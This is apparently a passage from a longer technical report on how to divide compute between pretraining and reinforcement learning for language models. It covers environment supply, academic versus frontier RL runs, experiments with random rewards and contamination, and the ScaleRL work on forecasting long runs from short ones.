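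This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess. The experiment does not show what RL share is best for mathematics, because the researchers used only one model size and did not compare splits of a fixed budget. For the version with the most pretraining, RL used at most about 8% as much compute as pretraining, so the experiment provides little evidence about runs where the two use similar amounts.

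### From chess models to frontier budgets

The chess law isn't evidence that the best RL share keeps rising with total compute up to frontier scale. The law is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so it would eventually predict scores above 100%.

The fitted law gives impossible scores, above 100%, when extrapolated to large models with enough RL compute. When the researchers refitted it with one model size left out, each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added about 1.7 points to the slope B, and each tenfold increase in model size added about 1 point. A model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens has 1,000 times as many of each as a 50-million-parameter chess model with 10 billion tokens, so its slope would be about 8 points steeper. Increasing RL compute from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, six tenfold steps, would then add at least 48 points. For a model with the lowest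 possible pretraining loss, the fitted law gives a score of about 68% at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the prediction at 10²⁶ is at least 116%.

For this reason, Shen and colleagues present the law as a local approximation. It describes the straightest part of an S-shaped curve they took from earlier work by Khatri's group. On that curve, the gains from RL are small at first, largest in the middle, and smaller again near the ceiling. At that point, additional compute is better used for pretraining, which can raise the ceiling, or for harder tasks. The best RL share could therefore stop rising, or even fall, at compute budgets far larger than the study's.

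### Pope's estimate of model size and training length

The chess study ignores a cost that matters a great deal to commercial developers, which is running the finished model for its users. A smaller model costs less to run, both for users and for generating RL rollouts, so it can be worth training a small model for far longer than pretraining alone would justify. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip company MatX and formerly a chip architect at Google, estimated how much longer in a blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. (Patel is an investor in MatX.)

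Pope started from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of pretraining compute. He had no inside figures for the other quantities.

| Quantity | Pope's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Division of spending | A third each for pretraining, RL and serving users | Rule of thumb |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 6 in pretraining, 2–6 in RL, 2 in serving | Standard count, except for RL |
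| Efficiency of RL and serving, relative to pretraining | About 30% | Guess |
| Tokens served by one model | 50 million a second | A tenth of a guess for all of a company's models |
| Time before a newer model replaces it | Two months | Guess |
| Active parameters | About 100 billion | Guess |

His derivation then goes as follows, with N for active parameters and D for the number of tokens in each use.

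1. When one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are about equal. Pope assumes that this holds for pretraining, RL and serving.
2. The three costs, in units of pretraining-efficient compute, are 6 × N × D(pretraining), 2 to 6 × N × D(RL) / 0.3, and 2 × N × D(serving) / 0.3.
3. Setting them equal removes N. Pretraining tokens come to 1.1 times the tokens served and 1.1–3.3 times the RL tokens. (Pope at first multiplied by the efficiency where he should have divided, then corrected himself and rounded the factors to 1 and 1.5.) All three token counts are therefore roughly equal.
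4. At 50 million tokens a second for two months, the model serves about 260 trillion tokens, which Pope rounds to 200 trillion. Pretraining should use about as many.
5. For 100 billion parameters, the Chinchilla rule recommends 2 trillion tokens. The model therefore trains on about 100 times as many.

The result is at least plausible. Pretraining at this size would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in line with estimates for the largest runs. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would go to a model with a trillion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Pope's model has a tenth as many active parameters and sees ten times as much text. That is 100 times the Chinchilla number of tokens for a model of its size, compared with about 34 times for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about 160 times for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

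The derivation is a much weaker guide to RL. Pope assumes equal spending on pretraining and RL, so the derivation can't be evidence that an even split is best. In the simple model at the start of this section, an even split is right only if a tenfold increase in either stage adds the same number of points. Patel suggested spending half on serving and a quarter each on pretraining and RL. Pope accepted this as equally valid, since a third and a quarter differ little in such a rough estimate, but it also assumes an even split between pretraining and RL.

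The rule of thumb is also exact only in special cases. If one cost grows in proportion to x and the other shrinks as 1/x, their sum is lowest where they are equal. If the other shrinks as 1/x², the sum is lowest where the first cost is twice the second. Pope acknowledged that a proper answer would need the actual scaling laws.

His RL figures also omit the compute used to generate tokens. Generating a token and then training on it takes 8 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training alone. If generation, but not training, runs at 30% efficiency, equal spending on RL and pretraining allows about half as many RL tokens as pretraining tokens.

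The 100-fold figure comes from the number of tokens served to users, which Step 4 uses to calculate the number of pretraining tokens. It would be the same if the model had no RL, although the podcast's heading attributes it to RL. The chess study is consistent with this, since it counted the compute for rollouts but not for serving users, and its best splits stayed close to the Chinchilla number of tokens for their pretraining compute. Because a small model needs less compute per rollout, RL does in principle strengthen the case for one, but Pope's estimate doesn't show by how much.

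Pope mentioned one reason to train for less time than he calculated. A developer doesn't know in advance whether its model will be good enough to release, and an abandoned model serves no tokens, so the expected number of tokens served is lower than the number for a released model.

### The supply of environments

Both the chess law and Pope's estimate assume that a developer can always find something useful to spend RL compute on. Pretraining could use text that people had already written, but developers have to build most RL tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline for building coding tasks, which started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from public projects. A language model worked out how to install each program. The pipeline then ran the project's tests and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and all the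 failed tests passed after it. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number.

DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, according to the same article. At the 1,568 tasks per step that Xiaomi uses, an RL run would go through all of them in 16 steps and then start repeating them.

In experiments by Qi and colleagues, repeating the same RL problems improved accuracy up to a peak after 8–16 passes. Their model had only 1 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether a frontier model could also make use of 16 passes. For RL to match pretraining in FLOP, MiMo-V2.6-Pro would need about 7,000 of Xiaomi's RL steps, which would use 11 million tasks, counting repeats. With 16 passes, that would require nearly 700,000 different tasks. Harder tasks with longer rollouts would reduce the number, since each one would use more compute.

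Developers can generate more tasks, for example by having a language model insert bugs into working programs, or they can buy tasks. Companies that copy websites for training often charge about $20,000 per site, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 500 sites would cost $10 million, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The harder constraint is probably the skilled labour needed to build varied, realistic tasks and check that their scoring is sound. Contracts with experts who write tasks in fields such as medicine and finance typically last at least three months.

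Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that to train a skill with RL, a developer must be able to run many attempts at once from the same starting point and replay them, as well as check the results with a program. Coding allows this because every attempt can have its own copy of the software. It is also easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents attempting the same purchase. Patel thinks this is one reason progress in using computers has been slower than in coding. Developers can solve the problem by using copies of the websites, which should become cheaper to build as models get better at programming.

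No one can adequately simulate an election, a court case or a new business. The developer gets only one attempt at each, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts at the same task, and the outcome may take months or years. R1-Zero's weights changed about once every 70 seconds during its main training run. If each result took three months, a developer could make only four sequential updates a year, and its chips would be mostly idle in between. RL in such fields may therefore use very little compute, even if each additional result is very valuable.

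Developers are betting that RL on millions of replayable tasks will produce skills that carry over to these other fields. Patel regards this as an open question. If the skills do carry over, the lack of environments for politics or business matters less, and it makes sense to devote a large share of a general model's compute to RL. If they don't, additional RL compute will mostly improve models at coding, mathematics and similar work.

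### Reusing a base model

Developers usually divide compute in stages, deciding how to use each new batch when they already have a base model. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of compute on pretraining and 10 on RL, and now has 90 more. Putting all 90 into RL on the same base model would raise its total RL compute tenfold. A new pretraining run would be smaller than the last one and, without better methods or data, would produce a worse base model. RL is the better choice until the developer has enough compute for a much larger pretraining run, although it could also continue pretraining the existing model in the meantime.

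According to Kourabi and Patel, developers also buy environments such as copied websites once and reuse them for later models, and they feed records of earlier rollouts into stages like mid-training. Each new round of RL can therefore start with more tasks and data than the one before.

When a developer plans to reuse a base model, improving the base improves every version built on it. Suppose the best RL share in the simple model is again 25%, and a developer plans four equally important versions, each with its own RL from the same base. The best plan is still to use 75% of the compute for pretraining and 25% for all the RL together. Each version gets 6.25% for RL, so its own RL-to-pretraining ratio is 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the whole series. Reuse favours RL most strongly when the developer didn't plan the reuse and has already done the pretraining.

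OpenAI may have been in that position when, according to Kourabi and Patel, it kept building on GPT-4o. They write that the company had pretraining problems during this period and has since fixed them. If so, OpenAI spent a long time running RL on one base model partly because of those problems, and this is weak evidence of how it would have divided its compute without them.

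## How academic RL experiments differ from frontier runs

Shen and colleagues could compare 36 combinations of pretraining and RL because their chess models were small. Most published research on RL for language models also trades scale for more runs. To test a method, a research group has to train several models under different conditions, and it can do this only if each run is tiny by a frontier developer's standards.

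### The size of published runs

A typical university experiment uses GRPO to train a model of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for a few hundred steps. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reused their settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, with 128 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and up to 4,096 tokens per rollout. A 300-step run with these settings generates at most 2.5 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that requires at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 390 H100-hours at 10% utilisation, which would cost less than $800 at $2 an hour.

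Some university groups run larger experiments. At Berkeley, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters with rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). DeepScaleR (2025), another Berkeley project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on progressively longer answers. Tan, Geng and colleagues, whose group included several universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, spread their compute over 63 models (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025).

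The larger published runs come mostly from companies. ByteDance developed DAPO (2025) with Tsinghua University, Nvidia published ProRL (2025), and the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 (2025). The main exception is Ai2, which extended the RL run of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model by three weeks to produce Olmo 3.1.

| Run | Who ran it | Active parameters | Steps | Rollout length in tokens | GPU-hours | RL FLOP |
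|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, per model | Universities and a public laboratory | 0.5–72 billion | Varied | Mostly 700–1,300 on average | Not stated | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Shao and colleagues, one run | Universities and Ai2 | 7 billion | 300 | Up to 4,096 | Under 400 (estimate) | Up to 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| DeepScaleR | University | 1.5 billion | About 1,750 | Up to 8,000, later 24,000 | 3,800 (A100) | 2–9 × 10²⁰ |
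| Cheng and colleagues, larger model | University | 14 billion | 200 | Up to 16,384 | Not stated | Up to 3 × 10²¹ |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | 14 billion | 90 | About 10,000 on average | Not stated | 4–5 × 10¹⁹ |
| ProRL | Nvidia | 1.5 billion | Over 2,000 | Up to 16,000 | About 16,000 | 0.3–1.2 × 10²² |
| DAPO | ByteDance and Tsinghua | 32 billion | About 5,000 updates | Up to 20,480 | Not stated | Up to 1.3 × 10²² |
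| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 10,400 | Up to 65,536 | 101,000 | About 6 × 10²¹ |
| Olmo 3.1, the extension | Ai2 | 32 billion | About 2,300 in total | Up to 32,768 | About 113,000 | 2–8 × 10²² |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | 253 billion | Not stated | Not stated | 140,000 | 0.25–1 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect | 12 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 740,000, with SFT | Up to 5 × 10²³ |

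The FLOP figures for Shao, Cheng, DAPO, R1-Zero and Phi-4-reasoning are calculated from the number and length of the rollouts, and "up to" marks figures that assume every rollout reached the length limit. The figures for DeepScaleR, ProRL, Olmo 3.1, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and INTELLECT-3 are converted from GPU-hours, assuming 5–20% utilisation. That range may be too high, since R1-Zero's utilisation was below 2%. Tan and colleagues give their own compute range. The number of parameters matters as much as the number of hours. Phi-4-reasoning's whole RL stage took about as much compute as a single DAPO round of 8,192 full-length rollouts.

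A frontier RL run probably uses between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower figure assumes 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and an RL-to-pretraining ratio of 0.1. The higher is near the middle of the range for Grok 4, whose RL would have taken 0.6–1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a ratio of 0.2–0.5. On these assumptions, a frontier run is 100,000 to 1 million times larger than a typical university run of 10²⁰ FLOP. It is at least about 3,000 times larger than the Berkeley run on a 14-billion-parameter model, and 100 to 10,000 times larger than the Olmo 3.1 extension. If frontier RL has since grown fourfold a year, these gaps have also widened fourfold each year.

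At 10% utilisation, the lower frontier figure is about 28 million H100-hours, which would cost $56 million, while a run like Shao's costs less than $800. The companies' published studies and Khatri and colleagues' project fall between the two. "Open research" therefore includes both companies that choose to publish such studies and groups that could never repeat them.

### Differences that compute doesn't capture

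Even with as much compute as a frontier lab, a university's usual experiment would differ from a frontier run in its training tasks. Tan and colleagues trained on about 50,000 problems, all in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 mathematics problems and, for one model, added 5,000 coding problems. DeepSeek trained V3.2 specialists in six domains and has since needed millions of environments at once.

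Training on a single domain is easier to study, but the results don't reliably predict what happens when a model trains on a mixture of domains. When Cheng and colleagues added the coding problems, their Qwen model improved at coding but not at every other task. They also trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. A researcher who tested only one model could have reported that mathematical training transfers to other tasks or that it causes forgetting, depending on the model.

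The answers are also short. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, responses from instruction-tuned models mostly averaged between 700 and 1,300 tokens. Many of the problems that developers face with million-token agent rollouts, such as stale data and crashed environments, hardly arise when a model trains on short mathematics answers. Two algorithms can therefore perform equally well on short answers even if only one tolerates stale data.

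Both kinds of research repeat too few runs, for different reasons. A frontier developer can't afford to run the same training twice. A university group can, but it often spends its budget on another model or another reward instead. Shao and colleagues' main results show one training curve for each combination of model and reward. Tan and colleagues ran each configuration three times, and Chen and colleagues averaged six runs in one comparison. The experiments with random rewards show that even three runs can be too few.

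University groups also rarely pretrain their own starting model, so they use an open one, usually Qwen2.5 for research on mathematical reasoning. Shao and colleagues list about ten recent papers that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Alibaba released the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can't check which problems and solutions the model had already seen. A frontier developer at least has access to records of its own training data.

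### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues tested how much this dependence matters by replacing the correct reward with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepScaleR problem set, kept everything else the same, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | What earned a score of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
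|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers from the original model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss produced 74% of the gain from correct answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with random rewards, though more slowly.

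The researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, improved with every reward except the random one. Ai2's OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat unless the reward was informative, and Meta's Llama models mostly failed to improve or got worse with spurious rewards. The effect also shrank on new problems. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

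Some of the gain on MATH-500 may reflect a low starting score. The same group reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that, without any training, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, almost as much as the random rewards did. In a critique of this and similar work, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few examples, which requires no training. If RL only teaches a model to answer in a format that suits it, comparing it with the model before RL overstates what it has learned.

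Formatting can't be the whole explanation, because the model also changed how it solved problems. Before RL, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also forced the model to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This alone raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

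So RL could raise the score by making an existing habit more common, and whether that helped depended on the model. But using code more often explains only part of the gain. If every answer had used code and 61% had been right, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. When the researchers rewarded incorrect answers only if they contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as before. They suggest that the model's other habits improved too, such as how often it repeated itself.

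### Why random rewards can help

A random reward should push the model in no particular direction, because GRPO's advantages then average zero. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards could still improve a model, and traced the effect to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the model. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so on average the token is pulled back. A token that starts at 50% reaches this limit at 60%, but one that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, so it never does. Clipping therefore favours tokens the model was already likely to write. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

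Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their repeated runs on the same model, training often raised the score without clipping and could lower it with clipping. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped updates. Shao and colleagues had also noticed that runs without clipping varied greatly and sometimes did well by chance, so the two groups' experiments conflict less than their conclusions. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still gives clipping as the explanation.

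Contamination is a more direct explanation for MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and gave the right answer to more than half of the problems despite the missing text. Qwen reproduced none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. Its training data evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems.

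To remove this advantage, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on those. Correct rewards raised its score steadily, while random ones gave small, unstable gains at best. They concluded that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and looks for the mechanism inside the model. However, the arithmetic problems differed from MATH-500 in more than contamination. Their answers were long decimals, and exact matches were so rare that Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close answers. The failure of random rewards on such a different task doesn't prove that memory caused their success on MATH-500.

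Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the model matters more. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had already been trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then collapsed as training became unstable. The score also improved with clipping. This shows that Qwen isn't the only model that can improve with random rewards, but it doesn't rule out contamination, since the researchers say that the training data of both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 included MATH-500 problems.

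Their theory also explains less than they claim. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct ones would together receive a push, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, of

n (G − n) / G

With random rewards, the expected loss from mislabelled rollouts exactly cancels the total advantage that correct rollouts would get from accurate rewards, so the expected push toward correct answers is zero for strong and weak models alike. In a group of 16 rollouts with 12 correct, the advantage and the expected loss are both 3. The noise is greatest when half the rollouts are correct and falls as accuracy rises above that. This can explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards, but not why they improve.

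The most informative experiments so far used OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training is public. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of the model that Ai2 had saved during pretraining and mid-training (continued pretraining on selected data). They trained each version for 500 steps of RL on synthetic arithmetic problems, with either correct or random rewards.

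| Version of OLMo 2 7B | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| After 3,896 billion tokens, the end of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion more tokens of mid-training | Large | 26.8 points |

Since the problems were synthetic, memorised answers are an unlikely cause. The results behind the average in the last row also varied widely. Four of the eight runs with random rewards rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%, and the rest stayed far lower. A group that ran this experiment once would have been equally likely to report a huge effect or a small one. Even with three runs, there is a one-in-four chance that all three effects would be huge or all three small. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points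 to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

In one of two further tests to narrow down the cause, Mao and colleagues trained the last two versions in the table on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. When the rollouts came from the mid-trained version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both learned from the same rollouts and rewards, the difference must come from the models themselves.

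In the other test, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one mid-trained version's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23%. A model can't learn mathematics from random tokens, so the training must have made it better at using abilities it already had. The researchers concede that the change may be superficial, such as choosing the next token more reliably.

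*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination probably explains much of the result on MATH-500, but not the gains on synthetic problems. For readers of RL papers, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 20 points on MATH-500, it has done no better than a random reward. Even rewarding correct answers gains only 7.7 points more than rewarding at random. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing several model families and including a random reward as a control.

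The result also limits what short runs can reveal about long ones. In Shao's experiments, most rewards raised Qwen's score within the first 50 steps, so a short run may show little beyond this early improvement. A frontier run that continues for thousands of steps will have made that improvement long before it ends. Shao and colleagues suggest that RL brings out existing abilities, but they limit this suggestion to the amounts of compute used in open research. ProRL claims that longer training does more than bring out existing abilities.

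### What small runs do well

The same experiments show why small runs are worth doing. Shao and colleagues compared five rewards on ten models, or 50 combinations. Even at 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, these would take 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, about as much as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL. A company has little reason to train its flagship model on wrong answers, but without such a control it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the reward.

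Small runs also let researchers separate the effects of factors that change together in larger projects. Mao and colleagues could give two models the same rollouts, rewards and starting values for the trained weights, then repeat the comparison 16 times. At the scale of a frontier run, 16 repetitions would take at least 450 million GPU-hours.

Open data makes these comparisons more useful. Ai2 publishes its training data and intermediate versions of its models, so researchers can investigate when in OLMo 2's training random rewards began to work and which text the model had been trained on by then. For Qwen, Wu and colleagues had to infer what was in the training data from what the model could reproduce from memory.

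## Predicting long RL runs from short ones and large models from small ones

A result from a 300-step run matters to a frontier developer only if it still holds after thousands of steps and on a much larger model. In pretraining, developers check this with scaling laws. They train several small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a large one will perform. Khatri and colleagues set out to make RL similarly predictable by fitting a curve to the early part of a run and forecasting the rest.

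### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues did most of their work on one model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems from the public Polaris collection. A standard step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. They held out another 1,000 problems for validation. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the pass rate was the share of correct attempts.

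The study's 400,000 GPU-hours went into three kinds of run. Short runs of about 3,500–4,000 GPU-hours compared individual design choices. The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, whose components all came from earlier work. They removed one component at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Finally, they ran ScaleRL for longer and with larger batches, longer rollouts, a larger model or added coding problems.

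They describe the pass rate R after compute C with a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For the standard ScaleRL run, the fitted ceiling is 0.61, the exponent 1.92 and the midpoint 2,542 GPU-hours. Suppose the model starts at a pass rate of 0.35 (a value chosen for illustration). After 8,000 GPU-hours,

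(2,542 / 8,000)^1.92 ≈ 0.11

R ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 / 1.11 ≈ 0.584

The model has then made 90% of its total gain. Another 8,000 GPU-hours would raise the pass rate only to 0.603.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and a batch of 2,048 rollouts. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when scores rise quickly and less regularly. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the forecast closely. A power law, the usual choice in pretraining, did much worse. Its fitted ceiling fell from 1.0 on the same data to 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

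The forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. With a starting pass rate of 0.35, the fitted curve rises from 0.624 at 50,000 GPU-hours to 0.638 at 100,000. A prediction of no further improvement would have been off by only 0.014, less than the 0.02 margin that the researchers allow for the ceiling. The result does show that the run stayed stable and levelled off where they expected, which several competing recipes failed to do. Forecasting the same endpoint from the first 10,000 GPU-hours, when about half of the gain was still to come, would have been more impressive.

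### Which design choices moved the ceiling

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects in the short runs. An RL system often uses one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm divides one probability by the other, so even small mismatches distort its updates. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer, which produces these probabilities, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

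The loss function, the formula that turns advantages into weight changes, also affected the ceiling. DAPO's loss clips the probability ratio, which can stop a token from contributing to the update. An alternative, CISPO, limits the ratio's weight but still lets every token contribute, and it reached a much higher ceiling. Leaving out problems whose rollouts all had the same score also helped, as did permanently dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The method of normalising advantages made little difference. Changing how generation and training overlapped mainly affected speed.

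In the longer runs, however, when the researchers removed one component at a time from the full recipe, every version ended within about 0.02 of the same ceiling. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without the 32-bit fix as with it. With DAPO's loss instead of CISPO, it approached a similar ceiling more slowly, with an exponent of 1.77 rather than 2.01.

Khatri and colleagues still recommend keeping components that look redundant in the full recipe, because they can add stability or efficiency that proves decisive in other settings. The discrepancy may arise because the components partly substitute for one another, so a recipe that is already stable gains less from each. Fitting curves to short runs may also contribute. With an evaluation roughly every 150 GPU-hours and the first 1,500 GPU-hours left out, a 4,000 GPU-hour run provides about 17 points for estimating three parameters.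 In either case, the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 depends on the rest of the recipe, so a developer who applies the precision fix to a different recipe shouldn't expect the same gain.

Larger changes to the training setup had clearer effects on the ceiling, as these fitted values from the longer runs show.

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Exponent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 768 rollouts per step | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
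| 512 rollouts per step | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Larger batches and longer rollouts raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but also increased the midpoint more than fourfold, so a developer has to train for much longer before either change improves results.

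### How a method can win a short run and lose a long one

The fitted curves for the standard and large batches cross. The table below gives the pass rates they imply, again with a starting value of 0.35.

| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts per step | 2,048 rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 34,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard batch leads by about 14 points, so a researcher who stopped there could reasonably reject the large batch. The curves cross at around 34,000 GPU-hours, and the large batch stays ahead after that. Changing the assumed starting value moves the crossing point but doesn't change which batch leads early and which leads late.

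Tan and colleagues found a similar reversal in much smaller experiments. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with 4, 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. Small groups of rollouts did better at low compute because each update used less compute, but larger groups did better with more compute. In ScaleRL, by contrast, changing the number of rollouts per problem made little difference when the total batch size was fixed.

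This is a serious problem for papers that rank RL methods. The typical university run described earlier takes less than 400 H100-hours, while Khatri and colleagues exclude the first 1,500 hours, on a newer chip, from their fits. Many published comparisons therefore end before the part of the curve that could reveal a ceiling. A five-point lead after 300 steps is evidence that a method is better at that length, which is useful to anyone with the same budget, but it does not establish which method a frontier lab should use.

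Researchers can reduce the problem without a frontier budget by comparing methods at several points and checking whether the gap is growing or closing. They also need to tune the baseline. Khatri and colleagues found that changing one clipping threshold in DAPO first raised the performance ceiling and then lowered it, so a badly chosen threshold could make the algorithm look inferior however long the run.

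A sigmoid also cannot forecast a collapse, because it only rises. In the ScaleRL comparison, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more rollouts reached the length limit before finishing. When 10–15% of rollouts reached the limit, training typically broke down and did not recover without intervention. Khatri and colleagues claim predictability only for stable recipes, but a developer may not know a recipe is stable until it has run for a long time. They recommend watching the share of unfinished rollouts as a warning sign.

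### Estimating the ceiling before the curve bends

Even for a stable run, the early data may contain almost no information about the ceiling. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

Early in a run, a higher ceiling and a later midpoint have opposite effects, so different combinations produce nearly the same curve. The standard ScaleRL fit has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. A second curve with the same exponent, a ceiling of 0.87 and a midpoint of 3,647 GPU-hours would give almost the same pass rate at 1,000 GPU-hours (0.390, against 0.387 for the standard fit) but a much higher one at 16,000 (0.84, against 0.60).

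Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of RL on Qwen3-14B. One was the sigmoid, and the other was log-linear, a straight line against the logarithm of compute like the chess law, with no ceiling. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

The log-linear and sigmoid curves fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, so those fits did not show which curve would better predict each run. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The model trained on mathematics and some coding began to level off, and the sigmoid followed it better.

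The fitted ceilings were even less reliable. After 200 steps, the two models scored 87.4% and 88.3% on MATH-500. The sigmoid fit gave the mathematics-only model a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, and the other model a ceiling of 90.4%. The ceilings therefore differed by almost ten points, although the scores differed by less than one.

The fitted ceiling also depended on the unit of compute. For the model trained on both subjects, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted steps, although both fits used the same scores. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such values as long-run limits.

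They also offer a theoretical reason why both curves fit so well. In a simplified model where RL changes how often a language model chooses each reasoning strategy, they prove that either curve is a close approximation over a short range of compute. The error shrinks with the square of the range's width. A good fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence for either shape. Shen and colleagues treated their chess law as a local approximation for a similar reason.

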